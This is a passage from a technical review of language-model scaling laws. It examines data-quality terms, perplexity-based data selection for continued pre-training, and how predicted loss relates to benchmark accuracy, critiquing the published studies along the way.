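Filtering lowered B tenfold, which reduces the data term, but it also lowered β, which increases it. Much of this is a trade-off within the fit, where changes in the two parameters offset each other. At 10 billion tokens, raising β by 0.01 leaves the data term unchanged if B rises by 26 percent. Raising β from 0.16 to 0.23 therefore requires a B more than five times as large, and the data terms for the first and last corpora differ by a factor of at most about two. Across the filtered corpora, the rank correlation between B and β was 0.96. Real differences in the text could produce that correlation, but so could estimation error alone.

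The floors are another reason for caution, because they vary erratically and lie far below any plausible entropy of text. Ardalani and colleagues examined this problem themselves over 299 pairs of training and test text, and found that the standard fit put the floor below 0.1 in 59 percent of cases. They cut that share to 3 percent by adding a penalty that pulled each floor towards an estimate based on word frequencies and on the distance between training and test text. The exponents still differed between corpora, so Ardalani and colleagues concluded that the differences are real. This is reasonable evidence of some change in slope, but not of its size, because even the improved fits had an average prediction uncertainty of 45 percent.

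They also found that the ranking of corpora changes with scale, since the fitted curves often cross. At Llama 3.1's compute budget, the best number of parameters differs by a factor of up to 14 between filters. But that budget is about 20,000 times what the study's largest model would use on its longest filtering run, so small errors in the exponents could produce large differences. The study also reports that removing exact duplicates, which made up 17 percent of the text, made training 100 times as efficient, which is hard to accept as it stands. If the duplicates had been worthless, removing them would have raised the average q by a factor of only 1.2. Either the duplicates harmed training or the extrapolated curves exaggerate the gain.

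A narrower range of exponents comes from Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, who trained 88 models on each of six corpora, including filtered web pages, mathematics and program code. They paired models that had the same size and token count but different training text, and found that the two losses were related by

L1 − E1 = K × (L0 − E0)^κ.

If κ is 1, both corpora have the same exponents. Across all pairs, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13, so a data exponent of 0.28 on one corpus would be between 0.25 and 0.32 on another. K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72. Although κ stayed close to 1, fixing it at 1 made forecasts for larger models substantially worse. With the fitted values, the curves predicted the losses of 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with 20 times the compute of any model in the fit.

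Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the best model size for a given computing budget is roughly the same for every corpus, which contradicts the 14-fold differences between filters. The choice of test text may explain part of the conflict. In this comparison, they measured each model's loss on the corpus it was trained on, so K and κ describe how predictable each text becomes, not which is better to learn from. When they tested models on other corpora, some of the relationships between losses curved much more sharply. For instance, models trained on text with little code gained less and less on code as they improved on their own text. The loss they were approaching could also be well above what direct training on the target would reach. A quality factor in the data term cannot represent that difference, because it doesn't change the loss that a model approaches.

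Ardalani's results also vary with the test text. Rankings of the filtered corpora by data exponent had an average correlation of only 0.32 between test sets, compared with 0.91 for the corpora of rewritten text. A corpus may therefore be high quality for legal text but not for fiction, and a single q per corpus would hide this difference.

Ardalani also found that mixtures of rewritten and original web text did better than either kind alone, which rules out a fixed value per token even on one test set. If every token had a fixed value, the effective count would be a simple sum, and the best mixture would always consist entirely of the better kind. Diminishing returns within each kind could explain the result, or skills that the model learns from only one kind.

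No one has found a text property that reliably predicts the data exponent, β. Two of Ardalani's corpora had almost identical token-frequency distributions but exponents of 0.18 and 0.24. Across all the filtered corpora, the steepness of the distribution was almost uncorrelated with β.

The same formula can fit every corpus even if its constants differ between them. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) predict the loss throughout training by combining a power law for the final loss with one standard curve for the path towards it. They applied this to published results from 25 corpora, with ten model sizes and 11 test sets for each. On one corpus, Dolma 1.7, the average error was 0.3 to 1.3 percent, depending on the test set. But they fitted the constants separately for each corpus and test set, and did not compare the exponents. All the models were also trained on 100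 tokens per parameter. As Kricheli and colleagues showed, the size and data terms merge when that ratio is fixed, so these runs cannot be used to isolate a data exponent.

The same paper shows how far ahead loss can be forecast when the makeup of the data stays the same. Microsoft trained a series of small models and then one with 2.8 trillion parameters, all with matched amounts of repetition. Bu and colleagues used the small models and the first three of the large model's 95 checkpoints to predict its loss over the rest of training, with an average error of 0.34 percent. They took the final loss from a power law that Microsoft had already fitted, so the result mainly tests how well they predicted the path to that loss. The forecast needed no quality term because data quality did not vary with scale.

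On balance, the evidence suggests that coefficients differ widely between corpora and exponents differ less, at least when a model is trained and tested on similar text. A developer comparing corpora whose composition stays constant can start with a shared exponent β, but should not trust the resulting ranking at hundreds of times the tested scale.

### Are these terms fitted after the fact?

One objection to a quality term is that it explains nothing. If every corpus has its own q, estimated from its own losses, the law will fit any collection of corpora, because each q just adjusts B. A formula with adjustable weights on several text measures has the same problem if the number of corpora is small. Chang's law is the most open to this objection because it has two quality weights and three main kinds of text, and no held-out result supports its correlation.

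A data-quality term has predictive content if researchers fix it before seeing the loss. InfoLaw meets this condition for mixtures. Its bucket scores came from classifiers and its densities from three mixtures, and it then predicted the loss on other mixtures without new constants. But all the mixtures drew on the same buckets of the same web crawl, so the law has not been tested on a new corpus. Qin's held-out models differed from the fitted models only in size.

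Loss-to-loss prediction comes closest to a test on new corpora. Brandfonbrener's team treated each of the six corpora in turn as new and used only eight small runs on it. They combined these runs with a law already fitted to 88 runs on another corpus, then checked the result against all 88 runs on the new corpus.

| Method | Runs on the new corpus | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
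| Separate scaling law | 8 | 0.450 to 0.975 |
| Law translated from another corpus | 8 | 0.986 to 0.991 |
| Separate scaling law | 88 | 0.987 to 0.992 |

Translation between corpora works because they have enough in common that a few runs are enough to estimate how they differ. This only partly answers the sceptic, because the eight runs already measure loss on the new text. None of these experiments predicted the loss on an unfamiliar corpus from properties of the text alone.

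### Quality after a head start

None of these studies set out to fit a quality term to continued pre-training. Their models started from random parameters, and a base model changes both the size of a quality effect and its appearance. Suppose earlier training is worth P tokens of the reference corpus, as in the head-start laws. The data term is then

B/(P + q × D2)^β.

With β = 0.28, halving q when training from scratch raises the data term by 21 percent at any token count. In continued pre-training with P = 100 billion and D2 = 10 billion, the new corpus lowers the data term by 2.6 percent if q is 1 and by 1.4 percent if q is 0.5. Halving the quality nearly halves the gain because the curve is almost straight this early in continued pre-training.

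The head start from earlier pre-training also flattens the measured curve, and flattens it more for worse text. Here both corpora have the same β, but the slope is 0.025 for the better corpus and 0.013 for the worse one. A difference in slope between two corpora is therefore weaker evidence of different exponents in continued pre-training than in training from scratch.

If the formula holds, however, relative quality takes less compute to estimate. Two corpora share the same P and B when the developer uses the same base model and tests both on the same target text. While q × D2 is small compared with P, the ratio of the early falls in loss is close to the ratio of the q values. The two runs need identical learning rates, and the developer needs a control run to subtract the schedule's effect.

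A harder problem is that a token's value depends on what the base model has already learned. A classifier gives a well-written encyclopedia article the same high score whether the article is new to the model or the model has already trained on it several times. Gzip's compression ratio doesn't depend on the model's earlier training either. Que's learnability coefficient avoids this problem because it depends on the base model, but measuring it takes a short training run. The base model's perplexity on the new text can be measured without one.

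## A scaling law built on the model's own perplexity

A base model's perplexity on new text depends on the text and the model's earlier training. Liu and colleagues at Ant Group and Zhejiang University, who are not the InfoLaw team, built a scaling law from this perplexity. Their paper is also the source of the claim that data quantity becomes an inadequate predictor in continued pre-training. Unlike the other teams that added quality terms, they ran their experiments on continued pre-training.

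### The argument and the formula

Liu and colleagues point out that specialist corpora are uneven. Biomedical papers restate known facts at length, and clinical notes are often repetitive. The base model has also already learned some of the material, and a token count does not show how much. These are good reasons to doubt that tokens are interchangeable. They also cite sharply diminishing returns, but this is a weaker reason because every power law predicts them.

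Perplexity is meant to supply the missing information. Text with low perplexity is redundant for the base model, they argue, and text with high perplexity is probably noisy or incomprehensible, so the most useful text lies in a "sweet spot" between the two. In the notation used here, their law is

L = E + B/(Q × D2^β),

where Q is the importance of the dataset. They first set Q = μ^a × V^b, where μ is the mean perplexity of the text samples and V is the variance. The mean represents difficulty and the variance represents diversity. In this version, the loss can only rise or only fall as either statistic grows. The measured losses did not behave that way, so the team let each exponent depend on the other statistic:

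Q = μ^(a0 + a1 × V) × V^(b0 + b1 × μ).

The terms with a1 and b1 are the interaction terms. If both are zero, the formula returns to the simpler version.

When the mean and variance stay the same as a corpus grows, Q is constant and, like any constant quality factor, changes neither the slope of the data term nor the loss floor. For such a corpus, the law therefore predicts loss from quantity exactly as an ordinary power law does. Unlike an ordinary power law, it also provides a way to compare corpora that have the same number of tokens.

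Liu and colleagues include no term for the base model's starting state because, they say, perplexity already reflects it. But the law's data term still grows without limit as D2 approaches zero, as in the original laws.

Q also does not measure repetition within the new corpus. Copying every document once doubles D2 but leaves the mean and variance unchanged, so the copies have the same effect in the law as new text. Low perplexity under the base model indicates only overlap with what that model has already learned.

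To justify the power-law form, the paper argues that language is hierarchical, with a few complex documents accounting for most of the variation in perplexity. As the corpus grows, its mean perplexity μ should then approach a limit as a power of the amount of data, and the variance V should grow as a power of the number of subdomains. The argument does not address how the loss depends on μ and V.

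### From the fitted law to a training set

The team drew many subsets with different means and variances from a PubMed corpus of medical research and used them to train Qwen3 base models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They fitted the law to 90 percent of the subsets and kept the other 10 percent for validation.

Their selection method, Distance-to-Optimum Selection, assumes that the fitted law has identified a best mean μ̂ and a best variance V̂. It then looks for a set of text S that comes close to both, by minimizing

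J(S) = (μ(S) − μ̂)² + (V(S) − V̂)².

Checking every possible set would take too long, so the method builds one greedily. It splits the corpus into random chunks and starts with the chunk whose perplexity is closest to μ̂. At each step, it tries each remaining chunk that fits the token budget and adds the one that gives the lowest J. It stops when the budget is full.

The method typically gives the two squared terms equal weight, although they are on very different scales. If the target mean is 13.5 and the target variance is 600, missing the mean by 10 percent adds 1.8 to J, while missing the variance by 10 percent adds 3,600. In practice, the method matches the variance, and the mean has little effect. Chunk size also matters, because the more documents a random chunk holds, the closer its statistics come to the corpus average, so there is less difference between the chunks to select on.

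Scoring the text takes one forward pass of the base model over the whole pool. Xie and colleagues, who used perplexity to select financial text, estimated that such a pass takes about 25 percent of the compute needed to train on the same text. Scoring 100 billion tokens to pick 10 billion therefore takes about as much compute as training on 25 billion.

### Results on medical benchmarks

Liu and colleagues compared their method with random selection at three token budgets. The table gives average scores for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ten medical benchmarks.

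| New tokens | Random text | Selected text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 69.32 | 69.32 | |
| 10 billion | 70.12 | 71.15 | 1.03 |
| 50 billion | 70.89 | 71.92 | 1.03 |
| 100 billion | 71.34 | 72.48 | 1.14 |

With 10 billion selected tokens, the model scored nearly as well as with 100 billion random ones. Interpolation between the random runs shows that the selected tokens matched about 75 billion random ones. The ratio is so large partly because gaining one point with random data takes two or three doublings of the data. When the compute for scoring a pool of 100 billion tokens is included, reaching this result takes about a third of the compute of the largest random run, rather than a tenth.

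The same results give no evidence that token quantity fails as a predictor. Going from 10 to 50 billion randomly sampled tokens (2.3 doublings) raised the score by 0.33 points per doubling, and the last doubling, to 100 billion, raised it by 0.45. The gain per token shrank, as it would under any power law. For the selected text, the gain per doubling rose from 0.33 to 0.56 points. Only one of the five selection methods compared had a smaller gain per doubling in the second interval, and the drop was slight. Three token budgets and a benchmark average are a crude test, but the curve for random text does not show the downward bend that a sceptic about token counts would expect.

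The team also tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, a much larger model, on seven of the medical benchmarks.

| Text for continued pre-training | Qwen3-14B, ten benchmarks | DeepSeek-V3, seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 69.32 | 70.59 |
| Random | 71.34 | 74.24 |
| Sampled by perplexity quantile | 69.95 | 73.95 |
| Perplexity below the optimum | 71.22 | 71.79 |
| Perplexity above the optimum | 70.56 | 70.52 |
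| Matched to the best mean and variance | 72.48 | 75.26 |

Random selection came second for both models, ahead of taking text from only one side of the optimum. On DeepSeek-V3, training on the high-perplexity text did not improve the average.

On three general benchmarks, medical training with random text lowered Qwen3's average from 84.16 to 83.94, while selected text left it at 84.16. Applying the method to a general corpus raised the average to 84.43. These differences are too small to establish much about forgetting.

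### Where the gain comes from

The average lead over random selection hides large differences between benchmarks. (The ten printed Qwen3 scores for selected text actually average 72.58, slightly more than the published 72.48.)

| Benchmark | Lead over random, Qwen3-14B | Lead over random, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Med | 5.27 | −5.26 |
| DiagnosisArena | 4.71 | 3.93 |
| PubMedQA | 0.70 | −0.40 |
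| MedMCQA | 0.53 | 4.72 |
| MMLU, medical part | 0.49 | |
| MedQA | 0.40 | 1.42 |
| MedBullets | 0.32 | 2.60 |
| C-Eval, medical part | 0.30 | |
| NEJMQA | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| CMMLU, medical part | −0.40 | |

On Qwen3, GPQA-Med and DiagnosisArena account for 80 percent of the total lead. The average lead on the other eight benchmarks is 0.3 points.

The difference between the two Qwen3 scores on GPQA-Med is probably a single question. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) counts only 19 biology questions in GPQA's widely used Diamond subset. The Qwen3 scores, 57.89 and 63.16 percent, equal 11 and 12 out of 19. Eleven of the paper's twelve GPQA-Med scores are multiples of 1/19. On DeepSeek-V3, the selected text did worse than random text by one question.

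*DiagnosisArena* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is larger, with 1,113 cases from reports in ten leading medical journals, for which models must give the diagnosis. If Liu and colleagues used all of them, the lead on Qwen3 is about 52 cases, which is more than chance variation in the questions would usually produce. But random text alone raised Qwen3's score on this benchmark from 41.30 to 56.40, while no other benchmark rose by more than 1.4 points. The model may have adapted to the style of case reports, or it may have trained on some of the reports behind the questions, since PubMed covers medical journals. Zhu and colleagues checked for leakage by comparing cases published before and after each model's training cutoff and found no significant difference, but they tested general models, not one deliberately trained on medical literature.

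The DeepSeek-V3 results are better evidence for the method. MedMCQA has about 4,200 questions, so chance in which questions were included cannot explain a lead of 4.7 points. Without GPQA-Med, the average lead over random text is 2.1 points on DeepSeek-V3 and 0.8 on Qwen3. So selection probably helps, although the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much scores vary between training runs.

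### What the validation tests

A better training set does not by itself confirm the law used to choose it, so Liu and colleagues also plot predicted and measured losses on the held-out subsets for models with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Most of the points fall within the predicted region. Liu and colleagues call this a test of extrapolation, but it is closer to interpolation because the held-out subsets come from the same corpus and the same range of perplexity as the fitted ones.

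A point in the plots can also lie inside the predicted region without matching the prediction for its own mean, because the region is a band covering all means from about 11.3 to 15.7. The paper gives no numerical error or fitted constants.

Only the variance changes in these plots. The companion plots of the fitted points use the same models and means, with D2 fixed at 40 billion tokens. Held-out losses at a single token count cannot test the data exponent, β, or show that a forecast made at 10 billion tokens holds at 100 billion. Another plot shows the fitted curves as training compute grows, but Liu and colleagues report no held-out test across compute levels.

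They also do not fit a law based on quantity alone to the same runs. At a fixed D2, such a law predicts the same loss for every subset. The plots for the 14-billion-parameter model cover losses from 1.62 to 1.69, so subsets may differ by as much as 0.07, about the reduction that doubling the data often produces. If the team tested every subset on the same text, this difference is their best evidence against using token count alone, because equal amounts of text gave different losses. It does not show whether quantity predicts the loss for each kind of text separately. The team could test that by fitting a quantity law with a separate coefficient for each subset and a shared exponent, then checking its forecast for a larger budget.

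It is also unclear which model's perplexity the law uses. The plots show the same range of means, 13.48 ± 2.17, for the 0.6- and 14-billion-parameter models. But after equal training, the smaller model's perplexity on the test text is more than 1.4 times the larger one's. If each model had scored the text itself, the means should differ too. One model may have scored the text for both, in which case the law does not use each model's own knowledge gap.

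### Why the formula has no single best point

The paper depicts the loss as a bowl-shaped function of the mean and variance, with a single minimum. The selection method depends on that minimum for its target. But Liu and colleagues report in their appendix that a1 is typically below 5 × 10^−9 and drop it, and the remaining formula cannot produce a bowl shape.

The loss is lowest where Q is highest. Without a1, the logarithm of Q is

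ln Q = a0 ln μ + (b0 + b1 × μ) ln V.

For any fixed mean, this is a straight line in ln V. As the variance grows, the predicted loss therefore only falls, only rises or stays flat, so it cannot form a bowl with its lowest point at an intermediate variance.

Both slopes are zero at only one point, μ = −b0/b1 and ln V = a0/b0. The second derivatives of ln Q with respect to μ and ln V are −a0/μ² and 0, and the mixed derivative is b1. The determinant is therefore −b1², which is negative whatever the constants are, so the point is a saddle, a low point along one path and a high point along another.

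The paper publishes no constants, so this example assumes a0 = 0.5, b0 = 0.1 and b1 = −0.005. The saddle is then at a mean of 20 and a variance of about 148. The table gives the size of the data term relative to its size at the saddle.

| Mean perplexity | Variance 25 | Variance 148 | Variance 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.48 |

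These constants reproduce one pattern that Liu and colleagues report, in which extra variance helps text with a low mean and harms text with a high one. For a variance of 148, a mean of 20 is the best choice. But the lowest values are in opposite corners of the table, and extending the table past either corner lowers them further, so the best point always lies on the edge of whatever range the developer allows.

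Restoring a1 can create a true minimum, but not with values this small. For the minimum to fall within the tested range, b1 would also have to be below about 2 × 10^−5, and perplexity would then change the data term by only about 1 percent.

The formula therefore cannot produce the bowl, which may come from a smooth surface drawn through the measured losses. A target taken from the best measured subsets could still be useful, which would explain how the selection can work even though the law has no minimum. In that case, the benchmark gains would be evidence for choosing text by trial runs rather than for this law.

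### Mean and variance as a summary

Liu and colleagues defend using the mean and variance by noting that these two statistics contain all the information a sample offers about the parameters of a bell curve. That theorem is about estimating those parameters, and it does not imply that two corpora with the same mean and variance will train a model equally well.

Perplexity is also far from bell-shaped in these data. The subsets have means near 13.5 and variances up to 1,600, or a standard deviation of 40. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation would put 38 percent of the text below a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value. The distribution must have a long tail of very high values, and a few samples in that tail can account for most of the variance.

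For example, a corpus in which 96 percent of the samples have a perplexity of 8.5 and 4 percent have 133.5 has a mean of 13.5 and a variance of 600. So does one with 99 percent at 11 and 1 percent at 257. Neither contains any text close to the mean. Matching the target mean and variance is therefore different from choosing text of moderate perplexity, and Liu and colleagues observe that their method selects text of both low and high perplexity.

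### Earlier selection by perplexity

The idea of a sweet spot comes from work on training from scratch, where the evidence is mixed. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) ranked web text by its perplexity under a separate reference model and kept the bottom, middle or top of the ranking. The middle worked best. Models trained on the middle half had a test perplexity about 1 percent lower than models trained on everything, even though the smaller set was repeated more often during training.

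Liu and colleagues cite a later study, *Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024), in support of moderate perplexity, but it found that the best range depends on the corpus. Ankner and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter reference model on part of a corpus and used it to score the rest. They then trained larger models on half of the scored text and averaged each model's accuracy over 33 question-answering tasks, adjusting for guessing.

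| Corpus and model size | Best half to keep | Accuracy, unselected text | Accuracy, selected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, 1 billion | Highest perplexity | 13.73 | 15.62 |
| The Pile, 3 billion | Highest perplexity | 18.63 | 20.67 |
| Dolma, 1 billion | Middle | 13.84 | 15.35 |
| Dolma, 3 billion | Middle | 19.20 | 19.79 |

The Pile combines 22 curated sources, while over 80 percent of Dolma is web text. Ankner and colleagues warn that the best selection rule for one corpus may hurt results on another, and they offer no theory for choosing the rule in advance. For already-filtered corpora, they recommend selecting text from the middle band of perplexity. *AutoData* (2026) uses the same band in its baseline perplexity filter.

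Program code does not fit the sweet-spot pattern. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) estimated how much individual code samples helped on particular tasks. Samples of medium perplexity tended to help least, but the pattern varied between tasks, and the differences were so small that the paper concluded perplexity was ineffective for finding useful samples.

The savings in Ankner's experiments were also much smaller than the roughly 7.5-fold saving in tokens that Liu and colleagues report in their medical results. Models trained on selected text matched the accuracy of the unselected baseline in 1.14 to 1.45 times fewer steps. When Ankner's team trained the 1-billion-parameter models five times as long, the gain on the Pile stayed about the same, but the gain on Dolma fell from 1.51 to 0.84 points. Selection also stopped helping once the budget required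 more than two passes over the unselected corpus, because keeping half the text doubles the number of passes. A developer with a small medical corpus could reach that limit quickly.

Selecting by perplexity can also change the mix of subjects in the training data. Keeping the high-perplexity half of the Pile nearly doubled the share of two web sources and cut the shares of PubMed Central, scientific preprints and GitHub code by at least two-thirds. Technical prose can be easy to predict because it is formulaic, even when its content is valuable. Applying the same rule to a mixed corpus before medical training would remove much of the medical text.

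In the Ankner team's experiments, selected text raised average accuracy, but accuracy on symbolic problem solving fell in all four comparisons. Perplexity on held-out text from the original corpus also got worse, rising from 7.83 to 8.51 for the 1-billion-parameter model on the Pile. This is expected, because a random sample resembles the original corpus more closely than a selected one does. In Liu's experiments, by contrast, random text gave the highest test loss of the four methods plotted. That would be surprising if the test text was a random sample of PubMed, but the paper does not describe how the team chose it.

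### Why high perplexity can mean novelty or noise

Perplexity reflects two parts of the loss: the entropy of the text, which remains however long the model trains, and the gap between the model and a perfect predictor, which training can reduce.

A clinical note might contain a patient number made of random digits. Even a perfect predictor can only give each digit a probability of one in ten, so the perplexity stays at 10 per digit however much the model trains. A passage about a recently approved drug might also start at a perplexity of 10, but fall to 3 once the model has read more about the drug. The base model has the same perplexity on both, but only the second is worth training on. Barnett's cat genome was an extreme case of the first kind, because training could not remove most of its high loss.

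Researchers disagree about what high perplexity indicates. Xie and colleagues took it as a sign of novelty and favoured high-perplexity documents, because the base model's original corpus probably contained little text like them. Liu and colleagues expect such text to be noisy. They propose in their appendix to measure the knowledge gap by subtracting the model's perplexity on its original training text from its perplexity on the new domain. This doesn't separate missing knowledge from inherent unpredictability either, because a domain that is inherently less predictable would show a gap even for a model that had mastered it.

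In *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) added artificial noise to a pool of supervised fine-tuning examples and found that ranking by perplexity placed the noise above all the clean data. Choosing examples by perplexity gave no consistent advantage over choosing at random. Averaged over mathematics, code and science, it did slightly better with 1,000 and 8,000 examples and worse with 2,000 and 4,000.

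Separating novelty from noise requires an estimate of how far the loss can fall. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, obtained one by training a second model on held-out data from the target distribution. Their score for each example is

current model's loss − second model's loss.

Random digits have a high loss under both models, so they score near zero. Text that the current model already predicts well also scores low, because there is little loss to subtract from. Text scores high when the current model predicts it badly but the second model, which has trained on similar material, predicts it well. In controlled tests on classification, examples chosen for high loss alone overwhelmingly had corrupted labels, while this score mostly avoided such examples. On a million web images of clothing, training on examples chosen by this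 score reached the accuracy of ordinary training in 18 times fewer steps.

Thede and colleagues score domain text in continued pre-training by the same kind of difference. This requires first training a model on the new domain, which Liu's method was meant to avoid by using a single forward pass. The extra model can be small, however. In the image experiments, Mindermann and colleagues trained one for 37 times fewer steps than each model it helped train, and reused it for all 40 training runs of five different networks.

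## From predicted loss to performance on tasks

Developers usually want a model that answers medical questions correctly or writes working code, but most scaling laws predict only its loss on text. A change in loss does not always bring a change in ability, so Thede and colleagues ran benchmarks as well as measuring loss in their German and legal experiments. To forecast a benchmark score, a developer can either predict the loss and convert it to accuracy or fit accuracy directly to the training budget.

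### Two routes to a benchmark score

The two-stage route starts with a power law for loss, often the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's own questions. A second curve, fitted to the same small models, converts loss to accuracy. It is commonly an S-shaped logistic curve,

Q = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L0))),

where Q is accuracy, b is the accuracy of guessing and k is negative, so accuracy rises as loss falls. An error in the first stage carries over into the second. If a = 0.75 and k = −8, the curve's steepest slope is 0.75 × 8/4 = 1.5, so an error of 0.02 in the loss shifts the predicted accuracy by 3 percentage points.

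Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested a direct alternative at Apple:

−ln Q = A/C^α,

where C is the training compute. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The law has no floor, so unlimited compute gives perfect accuracy, although they also offer a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that contain faulty questions.

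They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens of a mixture of 75 percent web text, 15 percent code and 10 percent mathematics. They fitted the law at 20 tokens per parameter, using budgets between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 operations, and predicted accuracy at budgets up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (mathematics problems). A power law with one smooth bend had a higher average error, 2.5 points, but was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks.

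They then compared both direct laws with two-stage methods.

| Method | Mean error on larger models, in points | Mean relative error | R² on the fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 1.5 | 2.0% | 0.986 |
| Direct, with one bend | 2.0 | 2.7% | 0.993 |
| Two-stage, linear | 4.4 | 6.7% | 0.943 |
| Two-stage, logistic | 4.7 | 6.4% | 0.974 |

The direct laws' errors are lower here than over the twelve benchmarks, so this comparison probably covers fewer benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-stage methods' larger errors to errors compounding across the two stages, and say that these methods often fitted the small models better. But the averages in the last column show that the two-stage methods fitted the small models worse on average, so a poorer fit may partly explain their larger errors.

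When they repeated the experiment on the web corpus C4, with 44 budgets, the direct law again fitted well on eight benchmarks, but accuracy on code and mathematics stayed at the level of guessing. The form of the law therefore held on both corpora, although the same compute produced very different scores.

A version with separate terms for model size and data is closer to what continued pre-training needs:

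−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β.

In Krajewski and colleagues' study, the average prediction error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which had either the largest budgets or 160 tokens per parameter. However, all these models started from random parameters, and Krajewski and colleagues caution that predictions for continued pre-training may require further variables.

Other studies have found that benchmark scores follow loss less predictably. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published results and found that accuracy, after a suitable transformation, was linear in loss in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the setup could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula to predict how a model's accuracy curve will continue. The network's average error on 66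 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for logistic laws.

### The text changes the link between loss and score

The two-stage route assumes that a given loss always corresponds to the same accuracy. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) examined a closely related relationship between loss on general text and loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Across more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing the pre-training corpus shifted this relationship substantially. Model size and learning-rate settings made little or no difference, and replacing the transformer with a different architecture had only a small effect.

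In continued pre-training, a conversion from loss to accuracy fitted during the first stage may therefore fail after a switch to medical papers. No run in that study switched corpora partway through, so the size of the error is unknown. A developer can refit the conversion from a single training run, because it provides many checkpoints, each with its own loss and accuracy. The accuracy of the prediction also depends on which text is used to measure loss. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) needed losses on more than 200 validation sets to predict benchmark accuracy well.

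Some changes to the training data preserve the relation between loss and task performance. Qin and colleagues found that, on every task, models of all sizes fell on a single curve from loss to score, whether they were trained on repeated text or on paraphrases. Both kinds of text came from the same source, so the subject matter hardly differed.

Subject matter has a large effect on how well token count predicts scores. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, collected 52 published models whose training mixtures are documented. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to each benchmark, then let each domain's share of the mixture change the data exponent. In their law, the exponent is

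β + sum over domains of γ_k × u_k,

where u_k is the domain's share and γ_k measures how much it helps on that benchmark.

| Programming benchmark | R², size and token count only | R², with domain shares |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| MBPP | 0.20 | 0.88 |

For HumanEval, γ was 0.47 for code and 1.34 for mathematics, so 10 percentage points more mathematics adds 0.13 to the exponent, minus the contribution of the text it replaces. These are associations among existing models, and the law uses 13 constants per benchmark. But Hamidieh and colleagues also trained new models on the mixtures that the law predicted would be best and worst, and the predicted ranking was correct. Many of the models were too small to solve the problems, so the scores measure the model's loss on the reference solution. All the models were trained from scratch rather than by continued pre-training.

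### Better loss, worse translation

A model can even get worse at a task while its loss on that task improves. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pre-trained 3-billion-parameter models on web text in English, German, French or Romanian, or on mixtures of two languages. Most runs lasted a million steps, about 130 billion tokens, without repeating any text. At various points in pre-training, they fine-tuned a copy of the model to translate from English into one of the other languages, then measured its loss on held-out translations and its BLEU score, which is based on how many sequences of one to four words a translation shares with a human one.

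The loss always fell as a power law in the number of pre-training tokens, D1. When the pre-training text matched the task well, BLEU followed

BLEU = (log(A × D1^α))^β.

Isik and colleagues measured the match with an alignment score, which is the product of the source and target languages' shares of the pre-training text, plus 0.7 times the source share, plus 0.8 times the target share. The table shows the results for English-to-French translation.

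| Pre-training text | Alignment score | BLEU as D1 grows |
|---|---|---|
| Half English, half French | 1.0 | Rises |
| French | 0.8 | Rises |
| English | 0.7 | Rises, then fluctuates or falls |
| German | 0 | Rises, then fluctuates or falls |
| Romanian | 0 | Rises, then fluctuates or falls |

With English pre-training, the breakdown appeared when the fine-tuning set had 42 or 210 million tokens. With the full set of 21 billion, pre-training hardly affected BLEU. However, the role of fine-tuning data is uncertain because the paper reports fine-tuning for 300 steps, or about 20 million tokens, which is too short for one pass through even the smallest set.

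BLEU did not always stall when the pre-training data matched the translation task poorly. For translation into German, it kept rising even when the model had pre-trained only on French or only on Romanian. A developer therefore cannot use the alignment score to predict whether BLEU will stall.

Loss and BLEU can diverge because loss measures the probability the model gives each word in the human translation when it has the correct preceding words. BLEU scores a translation that the model writes itself, where an early mistake can affect everything after it. Isik and colleagues traced the declines in BLEU to fewer matching word sequences rather than to its penalty for short translations, but did not find the underlying cause.

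They varied D1 and then fine-tuned on translation pairs, so their results do not directly show what happens as D2 grows. The pattern also appears outside translation. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that increasing training tokens from 0.7 to 2.7 billion usually improved predictions of molecular properties. A further increase to 5.3 billion brought smaller gains and some declines, even though pre-training loss can keep falling. In a related case, Springer and colleagues' overtrained models did worse after fine-tuning.

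### Specialist exams and model size

In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) used professional exams to evaluate continued pre-training. They started with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and a 58-billion-token corpus of Portuguese web pages. They used classifiers to select 8.4 billion tokens each of legal, medical and accounting text from this corpus. Each model was trained on about 58.7 billion tokens, either in one pass through the full corpus or in seven passes through a specialist subset.

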